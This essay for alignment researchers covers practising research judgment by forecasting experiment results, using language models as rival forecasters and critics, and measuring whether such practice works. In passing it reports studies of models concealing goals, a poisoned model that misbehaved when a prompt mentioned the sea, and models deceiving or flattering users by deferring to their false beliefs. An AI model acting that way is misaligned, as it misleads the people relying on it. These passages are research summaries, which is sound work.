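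Some agendas fail because too few people work on them or because the tools do not exist yet. Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to run experiments and write descriptions of neurons, which nobody could have done at that scale in 2023. To avoid concluding from such failures that the ideas were bad, a researcher can split her forecast in two. She might give a 30% chance that somebody spends at least two years of full-time work on an idea within five years, and a 50% chance that it works if they do. If nobody does that much work on it, she scores only the first forecast and leaves the second open.

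## Language models as practice partners

In a backtest, someone other than the researcher has to collect the documents, remove hints about the results, and write questions that don't give away the answers. Few researchers have a colleague who will do this every week, but a language model can do most of it in minutes. It can also make a forecast to compare with the researcher's, criticize a proposal, or ask her to explain her reasons.

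In all four exercises, the researcher writes down her own answer before reading the model's, because a model's advice is hard to resist. In Anthropic's randomized trial, professional analysts mostly chose whichever option their AI agent favored. The researcher also learns little about her own skill from an answer she forms after reading the model's.

### Turning a paper into a practice case

1. She picks a paper she hasn't read, using a fixed rule as in a backtest.
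2. She gives a model the file and asks for the question and the methods without the results. She also asks for five forecasting questions with numerical thresholds, including one or two about effects the paper did not find.
3. She gives the paper and the edited version to a second session, and asks it to remove any remaining hints without listing them.
4. She writes down her probabilities and reasons.
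5. She scores her forecasts from the paper's own results section, not from a summary by the model.

The last step matters because models make mistakes when they describe papers. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, had a model extract descriptions of methods from thousands of papers and checked some by hand. About 4% were incomplete and 8% were wrong. In one case, the model invented a component for a simple system. If a result surprises her, she should first check that the description was accurate.

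Their collection can also serve as a ready-made quiz. It contains 11,488 pairs of methods, each with a known winner, including 869 pairs that they set aside for testing and checked by hand. The pairs come from language-processing benchmarks, so practicing on them trains a researcher to compare methods, not to choose alignment problems.

In a harder version of the exercise, the model shows her only a paper's main finding. She lists the experiments she would run next to rule out other explanations, then compares them with the ones in the paper.

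### Getting a rival forecast

For her own experiments, she writes a forecast, then asks a model for one in a new session that has not seen hers. She can easily adapt the prompt from *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026). It includes the current code and its score, the exact change, the time limit for the run, and a reminder that changes sometimes help, sometimes hurt and sometimes do nothing. The model then predicts a score and gives a one-line reason. In the study, the three strongest models predicted less well when they saw only a description of the change, without the code.

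She then decides whether to revise her forecast and records any revision separately. Suppose she gives a 70% chance that a new set of training examples will cut a model's cheating rate by at least 10 percentage points. The rival forecast is 40%, because the examples are all alike, and she revises hers to 60%. The cheating rate falls by only 4 points, so the Brier penalties are 0.49 for her first forecast, 0.16 for the rival forecast and 0.36 for her revision.

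After 50 experiments, she can compare the three averages. If her revised forecasts score worse than her first forecasts, she is deferring to the model in the wrong cases.

### Attacking a proposal

Before showing a proposal to a model, the researcher scores it and writes down the strongest objection she can think of. She then gives the model the proposal without saying it is hers, and asks for the three most likely ways it could fail and the easiest test for each. In a separate session, she asks the model to make the best case for the proposal.

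She sorts the objections into those she had already thought of, those she missed and those that are mistaken. The ones she missed are the useful ones, especially after ten proposals. If she keeps missing the same kind of problem, such as a test set that resembles the training data, she can add it to the list of things she checks herself.

A model told to give three objections will give three, even to an excellent plan. To test whether its objections distinguish good plans from bad ones, a researcher can occasionally submit the original plans of two unpublished projects from her group, one that worked and one that failed. If the objections to both sound equally serious, she should use them as a list of things to check rather than as a judgment of the plan.

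### Answering questions about reasons

In this exercise, the researcher writes down a decision and her reasons. She then tells the model to ask one question at a time about a specific claim, without suggesting an answer. The model gives its opinions only at the end.

Suppose a researcher has decided to study how models conceal their goals by training a small model to conceal one. Two good opening questions are which features of the small model she expects to find in a much larger one, and what result would make her drop the project. If she can answer only the first, she has found a gap in the plan. She rewrites her reasons for the project and marks what changed before asking the language model for feedback.

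### How accurate the forecasts are

Bansal and colleagues had three models propose and carry out changes to programs for eight small machine-learning tasks, such as identifying dog breeds. They asked for half of the changes to improve the score and half to worsen it, so that predicting an improvement would not always be right. Five models then predicted the new scores. After they excluded failed runs and unusable answers, the researchers had 269 changes left.

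Claude Opus 5.5 did best. The actual results explained 49% of the variance in its predictions, and it correctly predicted the direction of the change in score for 82% of the ideas. About 43% of the ideas improved the score, so always predicting "worse" would have been right at most 57% of the time.

Accuracy varied widely by task. The share of variance was 94% for classifying toxic comments and 39% for classifying dog breeds. In one dog-breed experiment, Opus 5.5 predicted that a stronger penalty on large weights would lower the score by 1.3 standard deviations, but the score rose by 1.0.

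All five models underestimated large effects. For a change that really improved the score by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of about 1.2 on average. A researcher might conclude that she should scale its forecasts up, but that would be a mistake. The slope from actual to predicted change is 0.61. The slope in the other direction, from predicted to actual, is the share of variance divided by that figure:

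0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.8

When Opus 5.5 predicts an improvement of 1 standard deviation, the best estimate of the actual improvement is about 0.8, because many of its largest predictions are wrong. It also fails to predict many of the largest real effects.

Forecasts of this quality are still useful for filtering ideas. Under a simple bell-curve model, choosing the idea with the highest forecast gives about 70% (√0.49) of the best idea's advantage over an average one. But Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so chance accounts for some of the forecast errors. Also, none of the tasks involved training a language model.

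Models have a smaller advantage when they forecast experiments of their own design. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and asked for small follow-up experiments, each with a threshold the result had to pass. The models proposed 415 experiments, and other AI agents tried to run all of them, including those the models had ranked last. The models' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a base rate taken from the other papers.

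A new session of the same model, which had read only the paper and the experiment descriptions, forecast about as well as the session that had searched the literature and designed the experiments. A researcher can therefore get a reasonable rival forecast by giving a model a clear description. She may do better by averaging several models' forecasts, since she would not have to know in advance which model is best. The average of all six models' forecasts scored 0.179, the same as the best single model.

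Training on past results helps even small models. Mule and colleagues trained one with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics processor, to predict which of two methods would score higher on a benchmark. It was right on 77.1% of pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. This supports Wen and colleagues' finding that models can learn the cues for such comparisons from examples. On benchmarks outside language processing, though, the small model was right only 46% of the time, about as often as GPT-5. Guessing would have scored 25%, because answers that changed with the order of the methods again counted as wrong.

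A model's reasons can be poor even when its forecast is right, so a researcher who wants to learn from them should test each reason on new cases before she adopts it. One version of the small model, trained to explain its choices, was right on 71% of pairs, but its explanations often became superficial. For example, it would choose a method for being "more recent" when neither description had a date.

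### Choosing and inventing experiments

The models in Kanke's test also ranked their own proposals. In 38% of cases, their first choice was the experiment that a panel of three AI models later valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick from five. This is not clear evidence of taste, because taking the experiment they wrote first did about as well. The difference was 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −8 to 15.

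The models tended to write their most obvious idea first and then rank their ideas in roughly the order they had written them. So when a model lists five experiments and recommends the first, the recommendation adds little information. Models supplied all the ratings and no human researchers took part, so the test cannot show whether people would have chosen better.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, compared models with whole research communities. They gave six models the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and measured how closely these resembled the papers researchers published in 2026. The baseline was how closely the 2026 papers resembled one another. The proposals reached about 26% of that baseline in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas.

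The models often identified the same problems as the researchers but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. One paper addressed the delay caused by repeatedly loading different parts of a large model by training the model to reuse recently loaded parts. An AI proposal for the same problem left the model unchanged and added a system to predict which parts it would need next.

Similarity to published work is a questionable measure of taste, since a research community can be wrong. Zhong and colleagues therefore had 11 reviewers rate 192 proposals and papers without knowing which was which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers for presentation but 20 points lower for expected success, so good writing is weak evidence that an AI proposal would work. These ratings are opinions, and none of the six models was among the strongest available.

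This suggests that a researcher can practice by asking the model for a problem statement, writing her own approach, and only then asking for the model's.

In another test, closer to alignment, the organizers gave seven models only the main finding from each of four recent safety papers and asked them to propose the missing experiments. With 64 proposals per attempt, the models together found all eight hidden experiments for one paper but only two of seven for another. That paper showed that a model trained partly on recipes for poisonous fish behaved well until a prompt mentioned the sea. The models proposed varying the share of bad recipes and adding safety training afterwards, but they never proposed connecting the finding to inoculation prompting, which limits what a model learns from bad examples by asking for the bad behavior during training.

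This test counted a good experiment as a failure if it was not among the paper's own experiments, so the scores partly measure how predictable each paper was. A critic who was building a similar test also objected that four papers and a few samples per model were too few, that better prompts might have produced better proposals, and that many papers don't consist of one main finding with supporting experiments.

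### Where automated researchers beat people

These modest results seem to conflict with an Anthropic experiment from August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set teams of five AI agents to work on ten measurable failures in small models, such as deception and giving in to users' false beliefs. For up to 48 hours, the agents proposed training methods, tested them on several benchmarks, read one another's results and tried again.

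For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. On average, the agents first overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea in another 30 runs did not improve their results.

The agents' advantage may not have come from better judgment. They had about 150 scored attempts at each failure, whereas the researchers submitted about four ideas per failure, 30 in all, and could not revise them. If both groups' scores followed the same bell curve, the best of 150 independent ideas would still score about 2.6 standard deviations above average, compared with about 1.0 for the best of four. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

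On three of the seven failures, every human idea that scored above zero also damaged the model's general abilities. A trial run might have revealed that problem within an hour.

The experiment shows how much a fast, reliable score can make up for weak foresight. *TasteVal* is consistent with this, since its best model had a reliable score to work from. If a problem has such a score, a researcher can write down her best method, let the agents search overnight, and study what they found that she missed. For a problem without one, such as whether to study deception at all, she has no reason to expect the agents to have the same advantage.

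### Flattery, order, memory and the obvious

Language models may give in to a user's stated belief. Chen and colleagues included this among their ten failures because it is a plausible problem in models that people already use. In a study by Ho and colleagues, cited by Kanke, language models were also strongly biased toward judging research proposals sound. A researcher should therefore avoid asking whether her plan is good, and can instead ask the model to choose between two plans without revealing which is hers. She should also decide in advance how many times she will ask, since anyone who keeps opening new sessions will eventually find one that agrees. Bansal and colleagues did not find that models favored their own ideas.

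In *TASTE*, reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' answers considerably. In Kanke's test, models that ranked another model's five experiments put the one written first on top 39% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if order made no difference. The remedy is to ask twice, in separate sessions, with the order reversed, and to treat a changed answer as no opinion.

A model's forecast about a published paper may come from memory. Asking the model whether it knows the paper is an unreliable check. When the organizers of the test on safety papers did this, Claude Haiku 4.5 appeared to remember a paper that came out two months after the model's release. The critic who noticed this suggested giving the model only the title and authors, asking for as many details as possible, and comparing its answer with guesses from a model trained before the paper came out.

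Researchers can most safely compare their forecasts with a language model's on their own unpublished experiments. A model can prepare the materials for a backtest set in 2023, but its forecasts are a poor comparison because its training data probably covers what happened next.

Language models often converge on obvious ideas. Kanke asked each model to list ten follow-up experiments for each paper, and 44% of the 415 proposals matched something on these lists. For one paper, the four larger models all began with the same check, whether they worked alone or in teams. At Anthropic, 98% of the automated researchers' methods for addressing the tendency to give in to users' beliefs used the same basic technique.

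A researcher who practices with language models may learn to prefer what they prefer. She can also use their preferences to find her less obvious ideas by writing five ideas, asking several models for ten each, and seeing which of hers appear on no list. Those ideas aren't necessarily better. When Chen and colleagues made agents submit only methods that another model rated as novel, the winning method did much better in behavioral tests for one failure and worse in tests for another.

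### What happens to the learner's own skill

Help from a model can improve someone's work while making them worse at doing it alone. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) tested this with nearly a thousand high school math students. Some practiced with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version designed to protect learning, and some without AI.

| Practice with | Grades during practice | Grades later, without AI |
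|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Protective version | 127% higher | Harm largely avoided |

Both comparisons are with students who had no AI. The students with the ordinary chatbot had relied on it instead of doing the work themselves. The protective version more than doubled grades during practice, but afterwards it mostly just avoided the harm. Success with a model's help is therefore a poor guide to what someone has learned.

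In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), some participants could use ChatGPT however they liked on fraction problems and then had to solve others without it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that in the first paper's three experiments, AI help raised scores in math and reading, but people afterwards persisted less and did worse on their own.

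Other studies are more encouraging. A November 2026 Stanford review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues covers 52 studies that could test cause and effect. AI seemed more likely to help when students used it to understand material than when they had it do the work for them, though neither use helped consistently.

The evidence for committing to an answer before using AI is fairly weak. In one trial in the review, 97 graduate students in data science wrote hints to help others fix faulty code. Some could ask GPT-4 at any time, others only after writing their own hint, and the rest had no AI. Those who wrote first produced better hints once they had the AI's help, but the three groups learned about the same amount. With about 32 students in each group, the trial would more likely than not have missed a difference smaller than about 0.5 standard deviations. In another study, students who had to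 wait ten minutes for a chatbot did worse than those who could use it immediately.

Writing her own answer before consulting a language model gives a researcher something to score and protects her from hindsight bias. It may also make her more critical of the model. In a small trial, undergraduates who had to answer before consulting an AI rated it less credible than did those who could use it freely.

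Delaying the answer does not always help people learn. In one study, college students learned more when a chatbot immediately gave the right answer with an explanation than when it began with encouragement and hints. So once a researcher has committed to an answer, she can look at the result right away and spend her time on why she was wrong.

A trial with 90 Taiwanese tenth-graders gives some support for the questioning exercise. Students who worked with a chatbot that asked Socratic questions and gave feedback scored higher on argumentation and critical thinking than those who got feedback from classmates. In the study closest to research judgment, 65 future teachers in Germany spent five minutes refining a research question with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot asked structured questions reported feeling more supported in thinking critically, but this result doesn't measure the quality of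 their research questions.

None of the studies listed in the review tested whether practice with AI helps people choose better research problems or experiments. Classroom results may not carry over, because a chatbot can teach a math student a correct method but may give wrong advice about which research project to choose.

Until someone runs such a test, researchers should keep practice separate from work. A researcher with a deadline may reasonably ask a model to find the flaws in each of her plans, and the plans will probably improve. But if she never looks for the flaws herself, she may be no better at finding them a year later. In practice sessions, she should score only the answers she wrote before consulting the model. She should also do perhaps one session in four without the model.

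## Measuring whether practice has worked

Suppose a researcher predicts 60% of experimental results correctly before she starts practicing and 70% three months later. Her judgment may have improved, but she may also have been lucky, had easier questions the second time, or remembered some of the exercises. If she started practicing because of an unusually bad month, her score would probably have risen anyway.

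### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose she counts a yes-or-no forecast as right when she gave more than 50% to what happened, and the forecasts are independent. She accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists (a two-sided test at the 5% level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). To tell 60% accuracy from guessing, she needs:

*n* = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1)² ≈ 194

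Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% takes more, because luck affects both scores. In each of the two periods she needs:

*n* = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3))² / 0.1² ≈ 356

The table shows how long she would need to collect enough outcomes:

| Aim | Forecasts in total | At two experiments a week | At three projects a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell 60% from guessing | 194 | 2 years | 65 years |
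| Detect a rise from 60% to 80% | 164 | 1.7 years | 55 years |
| Detect a rise from 60% to 70% | 712 | 7.4 years | 237 years |

A researcher can accumulate tactical forecasts faster by predicting the results of papers as well as her own experiments. Fifteen forecasts a week would give her 720 in a 48-week year. Tactical forecasts can therefore show progress within a year or so, but a whole career is too short to show that she has become better at choosing projects.

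If she asks five questions about each paper and the answers have a correlation of 0.2, she needs 1.8 times as many (1 + 4 × 0.2), or about 641 in each period.

### A fair before-and-after test

A change in the mix of easy and hard questions can look like progress. Suppose a researcher gets 80% of easy questions right and 50% of hard ones. If 30% of the questions are easy in the first period and 70% in the second, her score rises from 59% to 71% with no change in skill.

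A colleague can prevent this by preparing both tests at the start:

1. The colleague picks 200 recent papers by a fixed rule and writes one yes-or-no question about each.
2. He sorts the questions by difficulty. If a question asks which of two methods did better, for example, a narrow difference makes it hard.
3. Within each level of difficulty, he assigns half of the questions at random to the first test and half to the second. She never practices on any of them.
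4. He keeps all the answers, including those to the first test, until she has finished the second.
5. Someone who hasn't seen her forecasts decides how each question turned out and removes any that are ambiguous.

She compares her accuracy with two baselines on the same questions. The first is the base rate from earlier papers, which she should be able to beat. The second is a language model, and she uses the same version for both tests and only papers that came out after its training data ended. If the model's accuracy also jumps on the second test, the questions may have become easier, although luck affects its score too.

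She can't answer new questions from memory, but she may still learn the habits of the colleague who writes them, such as a fondness for surprising results. A second person could write some of the questions to reduce this problem.

She could also take a ready-made test before and after practicing. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, a correlation of about 0.87. But a test that ranks people well may not detect small improvements in one person. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise tournament organizers who want to find the best forecasters to start with thousands of people and ask at least 100 questions.

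When outcomes are years away, organizers can score people on how well they predict what other forecasters will say. A newsletter article, also called *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, reports that this identifies good forecasters almost as well as scoring them on results. The method depends on those forecasters being fairly accurate as a group, which nobody has shown for alignment researchers' predictions about projects.

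### A three-month plan

This plan takes five hours a week, or 60 hours in all, assuming that she can make ten forecasts an hour.

| Weeks | What she does each week | What she records |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Answers 50 questions from the first test | Probability, main reason, whether she had heard of the paper |
| 3–10 | Three hours predicting new papers and reading the results, one hour reviewing errors, one hour on forecasts for her own experiments | The same, plus the cause of each error and one rule to try |
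| 11–12 | Answers 50 questions from the second test | The same as in the first test |

With 100 questions in each test, a researcher whose accuracy really rose from 60% to 70% would have only about a 32% chance of getting a statistically significant result. To have an 80% chance, her accuracy would need to rise to about 78%.

But she only has to decide whether to keep spending five hours a week on an exercise, and she can accept weaker evidence for that. Suppose she decides in advance to continue if her accuracy rises by at least 5 percentage points. She will then continue an exercise that does nothing about 26% of the time, and stop one that really raises her accuracy from 60% to 70% about 21% of the time.

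Before starting, she writes down what would count as failure:

- If her accuracy rises by less than 5 points, she drops the exercise or changes it.
- If she misses more than two of the eight practice weeks, the plan was too demanding, and the second test says little about the exercise.
- If she improves on papers but not on her own experiments over the following year, the exercise has not helped with the work she cares about.

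The last of these takes longer because after three months she will have only about 24 forecasts for her own experiments. She should also score calibration separately from accuracy.

Her accuracy might have risen without practice, just from three more months of doing research. To check, she can choose two topics, flip a coin to decide which one to practice, and test herself on both. If she improves equally on both, the practice probably wasn't the reason, unless it helped with the other topic too. This comparison needs about four times as many questions for the same precision, so it suits a group that can share them.

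### Whether the skill carries over

Transfer is improvement on real research decisions that comes from practice on exercises. It might not happen for several reasons. An exercise gives a researcher a clear question, whereas in her own work she has to notice that there is one. Exercises based on published papers may also offer different clues than real work does, since papers leave out most failed experiments. And she may know a rule without recognizing where it applies. For example, she may always ask about confounds in other people's papers but not think to ask when her own result looks good.

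Studies of training in reasoning mostly test people on problems like the ones they practiced. In Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues' *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (2025), training lowered students' tendency to commit biases by 0.26 standard deviations on average (95% interval 0.14 to 0.39). The trials were randomized, but all had an unclear or high risk of bias, and it is not yet known whether the gains extend beyond the classroom.

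A stricter test of transfer is whether people behave better in a realistic situation without knowing they are being tested. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) found 12 studies that either used this kind of test or followed people for at least two weeks. Only one used this kind of test, and it found some signs of transfer. The review concluded that there was not enough evidence that training to reduce cognitive biases substantially improves decisions in real life.

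*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* is an example of a strict test. The researchers gave 290 graduate students in professional programs a single training session against confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The students also worked on a business case modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, some before the session and others after it, and weren't told that the case was connected to the training. Those trained before the case were 19% less likely to choose the inferior solution that fit the favored hypothesis. This is encouraging, but the order depended on the course schedule and wasn't randomly assigned.

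Longer training can have larger effects. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) compared 113 students in a critical thinking course with 284 in other philosophy courses. The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case, such as someone staying in a failing relationship because of the effort they had already put into it. Once the students accepted the rule, they spent the rest of the semester applying it to harder cases, mixed with cases for other rules.

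Students rated how strongly facts supported a conclusion, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (very strong reason). On a bad argument based on money or effort already spent, the average rating from students who took the course fell from 5.4 to 1.4, while the other students' average stayed at about 5.5. Sixteen months later, on a new question of the same kind, the trained students averaged 1.9 and the others 4.2. The course had similar lasting effects for three other rules but not for a fifth, on which students had done well from the start.

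Bishop and colleagues also included two reasonable arguments, to check whether the course had only made students doubt everything. The trained students still rated these about as highly as before, though they were somewhat more skeptical than the other students. A researcher's self-test likewise needs questions about methods that worked. If most of the questions are about methods that failed, someone who has only become more pessimistic will seem to have better judgment.

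These results are still limited evidence about research judgment. The students chose their own courses, and only 94 of the 397 answered the last survey (28 of them from the critical thinking course). The new questions also had the same format as the old ones, which may have reminded students to look for a flaw.

There is even less evidence about forecasting. *Transfer Learning in Humans*, a literature review based on about 20 hours of reading, found nothing on whether skill at forecasting in one field carries over to another. It quotes Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner as saying that calibration learned in one context transfers poorly, if at all. The review's most promising finding comes from studies of people learning software. Training that encouraged them to make mistakes and think about them worked better than training that steered them away from mistakes, by 0.44 standard deviations overall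 and 0.8 on tasks where they had to adapt what they had learned. The advantage appeared only when people could clearly see their mistakes.

### Arnold's feedback-loop practice

Raymond Arnold, who posts on LessWrong as Raemon and commissioned that review, has made the most developed attempt in this community to train judgment by practice. In *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (2023), he argues that people can learn to think better even about problems with poor feedback if they learn to invent feedback loops and then practice a great deal. He considers building a better feedback loop more important than getting the exercises right. One of his aims is to train "research taste in novel domains," mainly for alignment.

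The program has five parts:

- practice on hard problems with clear answers
- reflect after each one on how to have solved it better
- look for exercises closer to one's real goals
- find better ways to learn from one's job
- leave some room for activities that seem useful for reasons one can't explain

Arnold began with *Thinking Physics*, a book of puzzles that need little formal physics. He worked on a puzzle until he was 95% confident, checked the answer, and graded himself mainly on what he had learned about thinking. He then asked whether he was getting better at the puzzles. Less often, he asked whether he was getting better at his job, which matters more but is harder to judge.

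In *Rationality Research Report* (2024), Arnold estimates that he needed 40 hours over two weeks to become noticeably better at the physics puzzles, and 30 to 50 hours over several months for a video game. The three-month plan above includes 40 hours of practice, so a smaller gain than his would not be surprising.

In *Skills from a year of Purposeful Rationality Practice*, Arnold described the skills that seemed most useful both in exercises and at work. They included taking breaks, putting complicated problems on paper, working backward from the goal, and having at least three plans or hypotheses. He also learned to recognize when he understood a problem. At first he checked the answer once he had run out of ideas, and he was usually wrong. Later he waited until any other answer would have surprised him.

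That account gives no scores and has no comparison group. A year of work could have taught him some of the same things, and he judged for himself which skills had carried over. *"Fractal Strategy" workshop report* describes a four-day workshop he ran, and its results are also mostly opinions. Nine people came and two dropped out. Participants rated the workshop 5.5 out of 7 on average, where 4 meant about as worthwhile as what they would otherwise have done. They would have paid about $800 on average, but Arnold thinks nobody made a major change to a long-term plan.

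In *Raemon's Deliberate ("Purposeful?") Practice Club*, Raemon says people should be able to tell whether practice is helping, and in his original post he proposes a good way to test this. A large group would work through the same difficult problems from several unrelated fields, each person in a random order. If practice helps in general, people who reach a given problem late in the program should do better on it than people who reach it early. Differences in difficulty cancel out because everyone faces the same problems. He also wanted a control group outside the program, and later called for other people to write test questions in fields he knew nothing about, so that he could not teach to the test.

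Arnold has not run this experiment, which would take a lot of skilled people's time. He also argues that a randomized trial would show only what works on average, while each person needs to know whether practice helps with their own job. That argument is fair for someone who has already tried it for months, but a person deciding whether to start has no experience to judge by, so the average would be the best available guide. Personal experience also can't separate the effect of practice from everything else that happened that year.

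One commenter on the research report doubts that much general skill exists. The commenter argues that breaking a problem into smaller ones is useful in every field, but that nearly all the work is knowing which pieces matter in that field. Arnold replies that habits such as asking "What is my goal?" still help in many areas. Both could be right if the habits help a little everywhere and knowledge of the field helps much more. An alignment researcher can avoid the issue by practicing on alignment papers instead of physics puzzles.

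### A trial for a fellowship

A fellowship could run the missing trial, since it already brings together many researchers at a similar stage. It could randomly assign fellows to one of two practices for two hours a week over ten weeks. One group predicts the results of papers, checks the answers and reviews its errors. The other reads and discusses the same papers without making predictions. Both practices are plausible, so fellows in either group have a reason to take part, and any difference between the groups is more likely to come from the predictions than from the extra reading.

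The organizers would assign people to practices within each mentor's group, so that one practice doesn't get all the best mentors. Everyone would take a forecasting test at the start and a different one at the end. To test transfer, the organizers could copy the Challenger study. Some weeks later, as an ordinary part of the program, they would give every fellow the early evidence from a finished but unpublished project and ask what to do next. Scorers who don't know which practice each fellow was assigned would grade the answers against a key written before the trial.

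The number of fellows depends on the size of the effect. With the same 5% test and 80% power, each group needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² people, where *d* is the difference in standard deviations:

| Difference to detect | Fellows in each group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 126 |
| 0.4 | 99 | 198 |
| 0.26, the average in Swaryandini and colleagues' analysis | 233 | 466 |

MATS takes about 120 fellows at a time, so a study of one cohort could detect a difference of roughly half a standard deviation. That is near the top of the range of effects for the short training in the Good Judgment Project, and a comparison between two useful practices would probably show a smaller difference. Detecting the average effect of that training would take 466 fellows, or about four cohorts. Adjusting for scores on the first test would reduce this to about 300 fellows if those scores had a correlation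 of 0.6 with the final scores.

Noisy outcomes increase the number of people the trial needs. If half of the variation in the final scores were noise, the trial would need twice as many people, which is a reason to use a long test instead of a single mentor's rating. Dropout is also a problem. If only 24% answered a later survey, as in the critical thinking study, 466 fellows would provide about 110 responses, and those who replied might not be typical. The organizers should make the final test part of the program and analyze each fellow as a member of the group they were first assigned to, even if they stopped practicing.

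A trial could also measure whether practice improves the choice of projects, which no researcher can measure alone. Each fellow who chooses a project provides one outcome, and the organizers can pool these outcomes. Suppose 40% of projects normally meet a standard set in advance, such as a result that another group reproduces within two years. To detect a rise to 50%, the trial would need about 776 fellows, with 388 in each group. MATS reports 446 fellows over four years, so several programs would have to run the trial together.
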